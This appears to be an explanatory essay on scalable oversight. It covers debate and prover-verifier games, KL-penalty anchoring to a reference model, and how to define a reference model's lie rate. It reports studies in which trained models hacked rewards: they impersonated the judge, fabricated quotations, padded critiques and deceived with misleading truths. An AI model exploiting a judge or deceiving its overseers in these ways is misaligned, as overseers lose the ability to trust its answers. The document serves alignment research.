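# Whether pretrained or supervised reference models are honest enough to anchor to

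## Oversight games, reference models and the KL penalty

Developers train large language models partly by reward: a person or another program scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This works as long as the scorer can tell good answers from bad ones. When supervisors can neither solve nor check the problems a model works on, they risk rewarding answers that only look right. Researchers call the problem of supervising such a model *scalable oversight*. In one family of proposals, called oversight games, models argue before a judge who knows less than they do, and the judge's verdict becomes the reward. Debate and prover-verifier games are both examples.

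An oversight game rewards a model for convincing the judge, which is not quite the same as rewarding it for being right. A common safeguard is anchoring, which means training the model with a penalty for moving away from a fixed earlier model, called the reference model. The penalty pulls the trained model towards the reference model's habits, so it promotes honesty if the reference model is honest, in the rough sense that it says what it believes. The safeguard therefore depends heavily on the reference model, and developers have only a few places to get one.

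### Debate and prover-verifier games

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game between two models, with a human judge. Both models see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge picks a winner. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle this last point in dispute, rather than weigh everything there is to know about the two places. If both debaters argue as well as possible, the outcome of that one line of argument is evidence about all the lines they left out.

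The proposal rests on a claim that Irving and colleagues treat as empirical: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Where the claim holds, they hope that both debaters do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Their first test used images of handwritten digits. A search program played both sides, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, and each revealed pixels to a judge that saw nothing else of the image. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels, but the honest side won 88.9% of the time when the debaters picked the six pixels. The judge was especially easy to convince that a 4 was a 9, or a 5 an 8. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that debaters could reveal only inked pixels, which meant an honest debater could not disprove an 8 by pointing at the blank space where its stroke should have been.

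A prover-verifier game has one arguer instead of two. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced a version in which a weak but trusted verifier earns reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, while a strong, untrusted prover earns reward whenever the verifier answers "yes", whether or not that is correct. One of the paper's tasks asks whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover learns to send coordinates, and the verifier learns to look there. When the image has no plus sign, the prover sends the coordinates of the most plus-like patch it can find, and the verifier rejects it. Such a protocol is *complete* if some prover can always get the verifier to answer "yes" when that is correct, and *sound* if no prover can get it to answer "yes" when that is wrong.

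In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models and grade-school mathematics. They prompted one prover model to play two roles. The helpful role earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier found convincing, and the sneaky role for convincing solutions that were wrong. In each round they first trained a verifier on solutions from earlier provers, then trained the prover against it. In the first few rounds, the sneaky prover found wrong solutions that scored at least as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. Finding them took more and more training in later rounds, as Kirchner and colleagues had hoped. But the method needs an answer key, because the rewards for both roles depend on which solutions are correct.

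### How a weak judge comes to reward a falsehood

In a game without an answer key, the training reward depends only on the judge's verdict. If the judge makes a systematic mistake, a falsehood that exploits it earns as much reward as a true answer, and more if the true answer is hard to explain. Training then pushes the model toward such falsehoods as it would toward any other source of reward. The mistake may be an ordinary prejudice. Irving and colleagues worry about a debater who opens with a false statement that the judge already believes. A judge free of prejudice can still be misled by what debate researchers call obfuscated arguments. As *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes the problem, one debater can, with little effort, produce a dishonest argument that the opponent has no efficient way to refute. Neither side can find the flaw in the time available, so the judge never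 hears of it.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind observed this in training. For *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they trained a Gemini model on hard mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge and the true answers held back for measurement. When the trained model faced the judge alone, its reward kept rising even after its accuracy peaked and began to fall. By 30% of the way through training, about nine in ten of its answers contained commentary impersonating the judge or a critic. Adding a critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7% and, more importantly, accuracy then stayed at that level. But the critic also exploited the judge. In preliminary runs it won nearly every debate by writing at length, until the researchers capped its critiques at 150 words or fewer. Against a deliberately weakened judge, it made up quotations from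 the solution it was criticizing, and the judge tended to believe them. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead to exploitation of the judge by default unless developers restrict the players.

Debate can help judges find the truth, but how much it helps depends a lot on the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people read debates between AI models on unfamiliar scientific topics, and the share who picked the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. An earlier experiment, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), found the effect its title describes,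 which supports the original claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But Carro and colleagues did not train their debaters to win, and the KL penalty has to make up for any advantage that truth loses once training rewards whatever works on a particular judge.

### Training stages and the usual reference

A language model is normally trained in three stages. In *pretraining*, it learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. The result is called a pretrained model, or base model. In *supervised fine-tuning*, it learns to predict the text of a much smaller set of demonstrations, typically questions with answers that people have written or approved. In *reinforcement learning*, the stage that includes oversight games, the model writes its own answers and training adjusts it towards those that receive more reward.

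The reference model is usually the model from the start of reinforcement learning, which in most pipelines has already been through supervised fine-tuning. Kirchner and colleagues used a small penalty to anchor their provers to a starting model lightly fine-tuned on mathematical text, including human-written proofs. The UK AI Security Institute's plan for a debate-trained research assistant, set out in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), starts from a pretrained model. Both kinds of model are trained by imitation. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes the cutting-edge language models of the time as reinforcement learners anchored to a "purely predictive" model, which was trained to predict what text comes next and never rewarded for the consequences of its predictions.

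### KL divergence in numbers

The penalty needs a measure of distance between two models, and the standard choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a trained model $\pi$ and a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, each of which assigns a probability to every possible answer $y$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Because the logarithm is natural, the unit is the *nat*. Suppose a question has one true answer and one false one, and the reference gives the true answer 90% of the time. If training moves the model to an even split, the divergence is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.9)+0.5\ln(0.5/0.1)$, or $-0.29+0.80=0.51$ nats. Other cases work the same way:

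| Reference gives the false answer | Trained model gives the false answer | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0 nats |
| 10% | 50% | 0.51 nats |
| 10% | 90% | 1.76 nats |
| 0.1% | 50% | 2.76 nats |

The last row shows why people treat the KL divergence as a safeguard. The rarer a behaviour is in the reference, the more the divergence grows when a model makes it common, and if the reference never shows the behaviour, the divergence is infinite. This depends on the order of the two models in the formula. With the order reversed, the even split in the second row gives 0.37 nats instead of 0.51, and a model could adopt a behaviour the reference never shows while the divergence stayed finite. Cohen and colleagues call the usual order "safety-conscious" because if a very bad outcome is unlikely under the reference, a small divergence keeps it very unlikely. They also argue that this protection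 fails when the reference merely imitates somebody trustworthy.

### The penalised objective and its optimum

Anchored training looks for the model $\pi$ that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the question plus anything the opponent has already said, and $y$ is the model's whole answer or argument. The reward $r(x,y)$ comes from the judge. Kenton and colleagues, for instance, polled their judge eight times and set the solver's reward to the fraction of votes it won, so six votes gave a reward of 0.75. If the opponent replies after the model has spoken, $r$ is the average reward over the opponent's possible replies. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over answers drawn from the model, and the penalty strength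 $\beta$ is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence.

Now hold the opponent and the judge fixed and let the model speak once, so that every answer has a settled reward. The best possible model then has an exact form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The probability of an answer under $\pi^*$ is its probability under the reference, multiplied by the exponential of the reward divided by $\beta$, and divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. The proof takes one line of algebra, which rewrites the objective in terms of $\pi^*$ as $\beta\ln Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the trained model, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

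*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), which derives the same optimum, notes that in practice many training algorithms only approximate this objective. And in a debate where both sides learn, the opponent changes too, so the rewards shift during training and the formula describes each side's best reply to the other at a given moment. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) applied the same construction to chess, Go, Hanabi and Diplomacy, using programs that searched for good moves under a penalty for departing from a model of human play. They played closer to expert strength than pure imitators did, and also more like humans. The anchor worked there because the researchers wanted to keep human style, and the imitation model had it.

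### What the penalty preserves

The formula does not refer to truth. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the optimum as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior, the reward as the evidence, and the trained model as the result of combining them. They also explain why developers want the penalty for reasons other than honesty. It preserves much of the reference model's variety. Without it, the optimal model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, and in practice the trained model's text becomes repetitive and less fluent.

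The KL penalty preserves the reference model's faults as well as its strengths. If the judge scores a true answer and a popular misconception equally, the trained model gives them in the same ratio as the reference did. An answer that the reference never gives, whether true or false, stays at zero probability however highly the judge would score it. Korbak and colleagues list dishonesty, along with offensiveness and social bias, among the undesirable features that language models pick up from their training data. The reference acts as a prior, so it matters most when the evidence is weak. When a judge cannot tell true from false, the reward carries little information about truth, and the trained model's honesty depends on the reference's own inclination and the judge's errors.

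Those are the questions for which people would run an oversight game. Irving and colleagues distinguish three kinds of task. Tasks that people can demonstrate suit supervised learning, and tasks that people cannot perform but can judge suit ordinary reinforcement learning. Debate is for tasks whose results people cannot judge without help. A supervised reference is trained on the first kind of task, but the game is played on the third. This mismatch does little harm in grade-school mathematics, where developers have an answer key and can reward correctness directly. Buhl and colleagues have in mind AI research problems that would take a person 5 to 15 days and for which nobody has an answer key. If developers anchored a system working on such problems to its starting model, the anchor would protect honesty only as far as the starting model is honest about them.

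## What it means for a reference model to be honest

A model can give a false answer because it is wrong about the world, or because it says something other than what it believes. The judge in an oversight game sees the same false answer either way. The difference matters more to a developer choosing a reference model, because teaching a model more about the world corrects its sincere errors but may only make its lies more convincing.

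### Truthful answers and honest answers

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give exact definitions. They consider an agent that answers questions about its environment, and they distinguish the environment as it really is from the agent's own model of it. Their example is an AI weather reporter. It reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and somebody asks it about sunshine, which no instrument recorded. An answer is *truthful* if it matches the fact. It is *honest* if the agent's own model makes no other answer more probable. In symbols, an answer $y$ to a question about $Y$ is honest if

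$$\Pr\nolimits_A(Y=y\mid o)\;\ge\;\Pr\nolimits_A(Y=\hat y\mid o)\quad\text{for every possible answer }\hat y,$$

where $\Pr_A$ is probability according to the agent's model and $o$ is everything the agent observes.

Suppose the weather reporter gives sunshine a probability of 60%, and rain and fog 20% each. "Sunshine" is then the honest answer and "fog" a dishonest one, even if the day was foggy.

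Friedl and colleagues chose this "best guess" reading because language models mostly make plain assertions. They acknowledge that someone could also ask for the agent's degree of confidence, or for something it believes outright, and that honesty would then need a different definition. A drawback of their choice is that the answer "sunshine" leaves out the 40% chance that it is wrong.

No agent can always be truthful, because none knows everything, but any agent can be honest. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with two football referees. One relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If they wrongly report a player offside and he rules accordingly, he makes an honest mistake that nobody in his position could have avoided. The other referee has perfect linesmen but believes they have been bribed, so he overrules a correct call. He is honest too, but his mistake comes from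 a bad model of the world rather than a lack of information.

### When honest answers are also true

Theorem 4.1 in the same paper gives conditions under which neither referee's mistake can happen, so that honest answers and truthful answers are the same. The agent must be in a position to know, meaning that whatever it observes, only one answer has any real probability of being correct. It must also be capable enough, which Friedl and colleagues measure by regret, $\delta$, the expected reward an agent forgoes compared with the best possible policy. Regret must stay below some threshold in the usual environment and under every shift in it, such as reports from a hotter country or a jammed wind gauge.

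The proof starts from an earlier result by Richens and Everitt, which showed that an agent with low regret under all these shifts must have learned a nearly correct causal model of its environment. The error in its probabilities is at most $C\delta$, for some constant $C$. In the real environment, the agent's observations make the true answer certain, so the agent gives that answer a probability of at least $1-C\delta$ and every other answer at most $C\delta$. When $C\delta$ is below one half, the true answer is always the one the agent considers most likely, so the agent tells the truth if it reports its best guess.

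This is useful mainly for interpreting test results. If a strong model answers an easy question wrong, that is some evidence of dishonesty, because the model probably had enough information to answer correctly. A wrong answer to an open research problem is much weaker evidence, because nobody may have enough information to answer it.

The theorem equates the honest policies with the truthful ones, but it does not imply that a capable agent will be honest. Friedl and colleagues also prove that correct feedback in training cannot guarantee honesty or truthfulness. The theorem also assumes that the agent's answer affects nothing else that its reward depends on. Debate breaks this assumption, because a debater's opening statement affects the opponent's reply, which affects the verdict. The theorem therefore fits a model answering questions by itself better than the same model in a debate.

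### Honesty as calibrated, non-strategic prediction

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) use the word differently in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which proposes a system that assigns probabilities to statements. They call such a predictor honest if it is "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic". A forecaster is usually called calibrated if about 70% of the statements she gives a 70% chance turn out to be true. Bengio and colleagues more specifically require the predictor to give the probability that an ideal Bayesian reasoner would reach from the same starting assumptions and data. A predictor is non-strategic if its output depends only on those assumptions, the data and the kind of model it is, and not on the answer's effects.

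A predictor that is honest in this sense may still be wrong. It may have too little data, bad starting assumptions, or too little computing power to get close to the ideal.

Answers that are honest by Friedl and colleagues' definition can still be badly calibrated or strategic. A forecaster who sincerely gives a 95% chance to things that happen half the time is honest in this sense because he reports his best guess, but he is badly calibrated. A debater who tells the truth only because the truth is winning also gives honest answers in this sense, but they are strategic, and he would lie if a lie started to win.

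An oversight game rewards answers for their effect on a judge, which pushes a model to be strategic. A model that has only imitated text has received no such reward, which gives it an advantage as a reference to anchor to. But that advantage may be smaller than it looks. Bengio and colleagues think that training a model to imitate human writing plausibly leads it to imitate human drives as well. Much human writing aims to persuade, so a model could learn persuasive tactics without ever being rewarded for persuading anyone.

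For a reference model in a debate, the belief-based sense of honesty is the more practical starting point. Debaters make assertions and rarely state probabilities, and nobody can check calibration on questions whose answers stay unknown. Non-strategic prediction is still useful as a stricter standard because it covers some kinds of deception that involve no false statement.

### Why honesty has to be a rate

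Under Friedl and colleagues' definition, an agent is honest only if every answer it gives is honest. No ordinary language model would pass, because language models give at least a tiny probability to almost any text, including answers they would count as false. If one lie in a million samples makes a model dishonest, the definition doesn't separate good reference models from bad ones, so it makes more sense to ask how often a model lies.

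How often a model lies depends on the circumstances. Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science Blog in 2025 that fine-tuning a model for honesty helped, and that adding suitable prompts to the fine-tuned model raised its measured honesty further, to 65%. The same model can therefore lie at different rates under different instructions, so a lie rate means little without the questions and contexts used to measure it.

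An invented example shows how a lie rate differs from an error rate. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers to questions on which it has a clear belief:

| | Answer is true | Answer is false |
|---|---|---|
| Answer agrees with the model's belief | 820 | 100 |
| Answer contradicts the model's belief | 20 | 60 |

The model is truthful 84% of the time and honest 92% of the time, so its lie rate is 8%. The lies include 20 answers that are true by accident, because the model tried to say something false but was mistaken about the facts. The 100 sincere mistakes do not count as lies.

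Existing tests define lying in slightly different ways. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) takes its examples from Liars' Bench, a collection of model transcripts. There, a reply is a lie if someone instructed the model to deceive and it answered incorrectly on a statement that it otherwise answers correctly. This makes it convenient to infer the model's beliefs from its other answers. But the definition leaves out lies that nobody asked for, which are the ones a developer would most want to find in a reference model.

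### Hard cases

Suppose somebody gives a pretrained model the opening of a letter to a newspaper, in which the writer says he has watched the horizon for thirty years and never seen it curve. A good continuation has him conclude that the Earth is flat. Whether the model has lied depends on which question the text answers. "The Earth is flat" is honest as the model's best guess at what this writer would say next, but dishonest as an answer to what shape the Earth is, assuming the model believes otherwise. Bengio and colleagues similarly distinguish factual claims from what they call communication acts, such as the fact that a certain person made a claim.

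Ordinary text rarely marks whether a statement is sincere or made in character. A pretrained model may continue a bare question as if it came from an exam paper, an internet forum or a comic novel, and each would lead to a different answer. Anchoring depends on the text that the model presents as its own answer for a judge to rely on. A letter the model writes in the voice of a flat-earther is not a lie, but the same claims would be a lie if a debate prompt happened to bring out that voice and the judge took them for the model's own view.

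Quotations work in much the same way. A debater who reports that a pamphlet calls the Earth flat has said something true about the pamphlet. Making up the quotation would be a lie. The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained against a weakened judge did something very close to this, because it misquoted a solution it had access to.

A true statement that misleads is harder to classify. Suppose a judge asks whether a bridge is safe, and the model, which believes the bridge is about to fail, replies that it passed its inspection ten years ago. Friedl and colleagues' definitions do not settle this case, because they apply only to answers that directly state the thing in question. The reply fails the non-strategic standard, since the model picked the fact for its effect. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open-source models and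 found that some could reliably deceive with misleading statements that were not false. A debater could therefore have a lie rate of zero and still mislead the judge in every speech. In a debate, the opponent can bring up the later inspections. The single prover in a prover-verifier game has no opponent to do so, so anyone measuring honesty there would need to count misleading truths separately.

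Finally, a model may have no settled belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give the example of whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. If a model gives each answer a probability of exactly one half, both are honest by the "best guess" definition. At 51% to 49%, the less likely one becomes dishonest, which seems far too strict. A related problem arises when a model samples its answers randomly. If it finds one answer 60% likely and the other 40%, and gives them in those proportions, 40% of its answers are dishonest by the definition, although together they represent its uncertainty perfectly. It seems better to leave such questions out of a lie rate and report how many were left out.

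### Whether language models have beliefs at all

Some critics would say that a language model has no beliefs about anything, so it can neither lie nor be honest. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) describes two well-known versions of this objection and rejects both. Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a language model is a "stochastic parrot", which stitches together sequences of words without any reference to meaning. Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model only models which words are likely to follow which. He accepted that it contains knowledge in the way that an encyclopedia does, but someone who says Wikipedia "knows" that Burundi is south of Rwanda is using a figure of speech.

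Levinstein and Herrmann reply that it is too quick to infer how a system works from what it was trained to do. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, not for believing true things, but people keep track of the truth in many areas because it helps. Keeping track of the truth might similarly help a model predict the next word of a chemistry textbook. Levinstein and Herrmann consider it largely an empirical question whether models do this.

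Levinstein and Herrmann's own experiments show how hard that question is to answer. They used probes, small separate programs that learn to predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. On LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta with 33 billion parameters, probes classified scientific statements with 81% to 83% accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann then negated the statements, turning "the earth orbits the sun" into "the earth doesn't orbit the sun". Probes trained only on positive sentences about other subjects scored 37% to 41% on the negated statements, worse than guessing. Even after training that included the positive originals and some negated sentences about companies, probes scored only 53% to 60%. The probes had apparently learned a feature that correlated with truth only in the training sentences, so these results are stronger evidence against the probes than against the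 model having beliefs.

In their later paper, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for treating an internal representation in a model as a belief. It should be *accurate* on facts the model can be expected to know. It should be *coherent*, staying the same when a sentence is reworded and reversing when the sentence is negated. It should be *uniform*, working the same way across subjects, such as cities and numbers. And the model should *use* it, so that changing it changes the output in the expected direction. All four are matters of degree, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that language models might fail them. In that case, they think, describing models as having beliefs would not be very useful.

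Another reply looks only at behaviour, and holds that a system has beliefs if supposing that it does lets an observer predict what it will do. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked for 16 outputs, some of them probability estimates and others decisions, such as whether to accept a bet at certain odds. They used one kind of output to infer a single number for each case, the model's supposed degree of belief, and then used that number to predict the other kind. For highly capable models, the predictions put outputs in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time. The predictions were much less accurate for less capable models.

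This is fairly good evidence that talk of belief is useful for strong models, at least on decisions like these. It is less reassuring about weaker models, which developers might prefer as references because they are easier to inspect. Smolin and Wilder also ask whose belief the number represents, which could be that of the underlying network, one running conversation, or a character the model is playing. When they branched a model's reasoning partway through and questioned the branches independently, they found its beliefs changed meaningfully as it reasoned. A model's belief may therefore change during a debate, so a changed answer is not necessarily a lie.

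Behavioural evidence can miss a consistent lie, which is a serious weakness here. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), designed to separate honesty from accuracy, counts an answer as a model's belief if the model gives it consistently across related questions. Larger models pass these consistency checks more often. But a model that told the same lie in every context would also pass, and the test would record the lie as a sincere mistake. Detecting such a model requires evidence other than its answers.

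That evidence is not yet very good. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed, with the hidden beliefs visible in their written reasoning. Detectors that used internal activity or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that lied because of a prompt. A judge that read the reasoning did better, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 82%, but this was partly because the selection of models favoured beliefs that showed up in the reasoning. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

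So the objection limits where a lie rate applies but doesn't make it useless. When a strong model answers consistently and acts on its answers, it has something to report honestly or dishonestly. If its answers change with the wording of the question, it may not, and a low lie rate wouldn't show that the model is honest.

### A working definition

The lie rate of a reference model is the share of its answers, on a stated set of questions and contexts, that contradict what it believes. Let $S$ be a set of pairs, each consisting of a question $x$ and a context $c$. The context is everything else in the prompt, such as instructions and an opponent's earlier speeches. Then

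$$\text{lie rate}(\pi_{\text{ref}},S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,c)\in S}\;\sum_{y\in C(x,c)}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,c),$$

where $C(x,c)$ contains the answers that contradict the model's belief about $x$. In practice, a tester estimates the inner sum by drawing many answers and counting.

The model's belief is the answer it settles on across several neutral wordings of the question, given the same evidence but no instruction or incentive to favour a side. Testers can override this answer if they have good enough internal evidence. The set $S$ includes only questions on which the model has a settled belief, and only text that it presents as its own answer. A refusal does not count as a lie, so a model that refuses everything has a lie rate of zero. Testers should therefore report refusals alongside the lie rate, as well as sincere errors, misleading truths and the questions they left out.

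A reference model is honest enough to anchor to only if its lie rate is low on a set $S$ that resembles the training prompts, because the KL penalty compares the two models only on those prompts. A low lie rate on trivia questions, with no opponent and no judge to persuade, may not carry over to the training prompts.

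## Honesty when a debater is assigned a side

In many debate experiments, the experimenters give two debaters contradictory answers to defend, so one of them always has to defend a falsehood. If both debaters are copies of the same model, and the model has a settled belief about the question, half of the speeches argue against that belief. The KL penalty covers those speeches too, so it pulls the trained model towards whatever the reference model does when asked to argue for a falsehood.

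Defending an assigned side is not necessarily lying. A jury understands that a barrister who calls her client innocent is doing her job, and a judge who knows that the debaters did not choose their sides need not take "the answer is B" as anyone's opinion. But the judge still relies on the claims that support the answer, such as what a source contains or what a calculation gives, and nobody assigned those claims to the debater. So anyone who wants an honest debater has to decide which of its statements must be honest, and there are at least four reasonable standards for this.

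### Four standards applied to one debate

Carro and colleagues, in their October 2026 experiment with human and AI judges, took one of their topics from the history of supersonic flight. The true statement was that US policy in the 1970s limited an existing market, and the false one was that it focused on exploratory research. Suppose a model has to defend the false statement. It knows that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, and that the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. It also knows one fact that helps its side: Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, before a prototype had flown. These invented speeches show what a reference model might say under each standard:

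| Standard | Speech for the false statement |
|---|---|
| Concession | "I think the other statement is right. Concorde was in service, and US rules limited where it could fly." |
| Sincere advocacy | "Congress paid for the development of a supersonic airliner for years, and ended the project before a prototype flew." |
| Labelled advocacy | "I was assigned this side. The best evidence for it is that Congress paid for years of development on an airliner that never flew." |
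| Honesty of the exchange | "No supersonic airliner ever entered service, so there was no market to limit." (The opponent then brings up Concorde.) |

The penalty can preserve the most honesty when the reference concedes. Such a reference rarely defends the false statement, so a trained model that starts defending it moves far from the reference. But conceding loses the debate, so the reward discourages it. Suppose that on false-side prompts the reference concedes 70% of the time, argues from true claims 25% of the time and lies 5% of the time, and that the judge's average rewards for these are 0, 0.3 and 0.5. With a penalty strength of 0.5, the formula for the penalised optimum gives 54% concession and 11% lying. With a strength of 0.1, it gives 5% concession and 56% lying.

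Refusing to argue is also honest, and if the reference refuses only on the false side, the judge learns almost as much from the refusal as from a concession. But refusing and conceding both end the debate, which does no harm when the model is right. When it is sincerely wrong, both copies agree on the mistake and the judge never hears an objection.

Sincere advocacy keeps the debate going because the reference still argues its side, but it asserts only what it believes. Anchoring to this reference preserves the accuracy of individual claims but not balance, because the reference already picks its facts for their effect. A judge who had never heard of Concorde could easily draw the wrong conclusion from the speech in the table, even though every word of it is true. Some false answers have no true evidence behind them, so a debater who has to argue for one, such as that seven times eight is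 54, can only concede, say nothing useful or lie.

Labelled advocacy presents the same evidence with a label that explains how to interpret it. How well the label survives training depends on what it reveals. "I was assigned this side" is true of both debaters, so it doesn't show the judge which of them is wrong, and the debater loses little by saying it. "This is the best evidence I know of, and it does not convince me" would reveal which side is false, so the reward would discourage it much as it discourages concession. Developers can avoid part of this problem by putting the label in the judge's instructions, where training the debater cannot remove it. Kenton and colleagues did something like this when they warned their judge that the critic was told to find flaws even in correct solutions.

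If only the exchange as a whole has to be honest, a debater may give a false speech as long as the opponent can expose it and the judge ends up with the truth. This standard is close to the original case for debate, and it may be the right way to assess a debate protocol. It is not much use for choosing a reference, because the honesty of an exchange depends on both debaters and the judge, while the KL penalty compares only one model's speeches with the reference's. A reference that meets only this standard may bluff whenever it is assigned the false side, and anchoring to it would preserve the bluffing.

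### Experiments that assign the answers

Several of the best-known debate experiments assigned debaters their answers. In 2024, Khan and colleagues used reading-comprehension questions about a passage that only the debaters could see. According to Carro and colleagues, debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in this setting, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. Debate's advantage over a single adviser shrinks when the judge can read the passage too, which suggests that part of the benefit came from debaters supplying evidence from the passage.

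Also in 2024, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters on questions of this kind through self-play, and their judges became more accurate. According to Kenton and colleagues, each debater had a 50% chance of being assigned the incorrect answer. The training method was direct preference optimisation, which other researchers had derived from the same KL-penalised objective that anchoring uses. In such a setup, half of the pull towards the reference comes from prompts that ask for a wrong answer. The pull is towards honesty only if the reference is honest, by some standard, on those prompts.

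Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, ten for each of ten scientific and technological topics, and had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate each pair for three rounds. The prompt told debaters never to concede or abandon their statement, and that winning was the primary objective. Each debater also had to reason from a general belief that matched its side, "even if it conflicts with your prior knowledge." On supersonic flight, the general belief for the false side was that supersonic aircraft had never existed. A debater assigned the false side could not argue sincerely, because it had to build its case on a premise it knew to be false.

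Carro and colleagues made the rule because they expected that the two debaters, which developers had fine-tuned to be truthful, might otherwise converge on one position and express it in different words. If they were right, ordinary fine-tuning already pushes models towards something like concession, and the experimenters had to override that tendency with a prompt.

The results fairly test whether an exchange can be honest overall when half of its speeches are dishonest. Human judges became more accurate after the debates, but not after questioning a single consultant who argued for one assigned answer (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Combining the votes of several people who had read a debate, with more weight for the confident ones, was 65.3% accurate. More than four in ten individual judges still chose the false statement after a debate.

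AI judges did less well, particularly when they started with a mistaken belief. In some runs, the experimenters told the judge to hold a false general belief about the topic. In those runs, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved, but only from 3.5% to 20.2%. So it would be risky to excuse a reference model's false speeches by assuming the debate will correct them, at least when an AI judge shares the error. The results also don't show what would happen after the false side had practiced through training.

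### Letting the model choose its side

An experimenter can instead ask the model what it thinks and let it defend that answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), an earlier paper led by Kenton, compared two ways of doing this. In *open consultancy*, a single model chooses an answer and argues for it. In *open debate*, one debater defends the answer the same model gives when asked directly, and a second debater opposes it.

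In open consultancy, the judge was equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. In open debate, the judge followed the debater's choice less often. This made the judge slightly less accurate when the choice was correct, but also less likely to reward a wrong answer, because the opponent argued against the model's sincere mistakes.

Open debate still produces as many insincere speeches as debate in which the experimenter assigns both sides. If there are two answers and both debaters are the same model, the debater who chooses a side always argues for the answer the model believes, and the opponent has to argue against it, so half of the speeches are insincere. The main gain for anchoring is that the insincere speeches all come from one role, so developers can test and train that role separately.

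Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let both debaters choose their positions. A proposer solves a problem and argues for its solution, and a critic decides whether to agree. They can both win or both lose. The researchers tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge, three on 976 programming problems and two on 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well it identifies correct and incorrect solutions. Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points on three of the five pairings, compared with letting the proposer argue alone. On those three, the judge also approved wrong solutions 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often. The critic made no measurable difference on the other two.

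Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. They caution that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. They also found that a single critique did about as well as one followed by rebuttals.

These results suggest that a debate can be useful without anyone deliberately defending a falsehood. Such a protocol also suits anchoring best, because an honest reference model can say what it thinks in either role. But the critic was not trained in this experiment. For a critic to keep agreeing with correct solutions during training, the game must let it win by agreeing, and many games do not.

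### When the reward assigns the side

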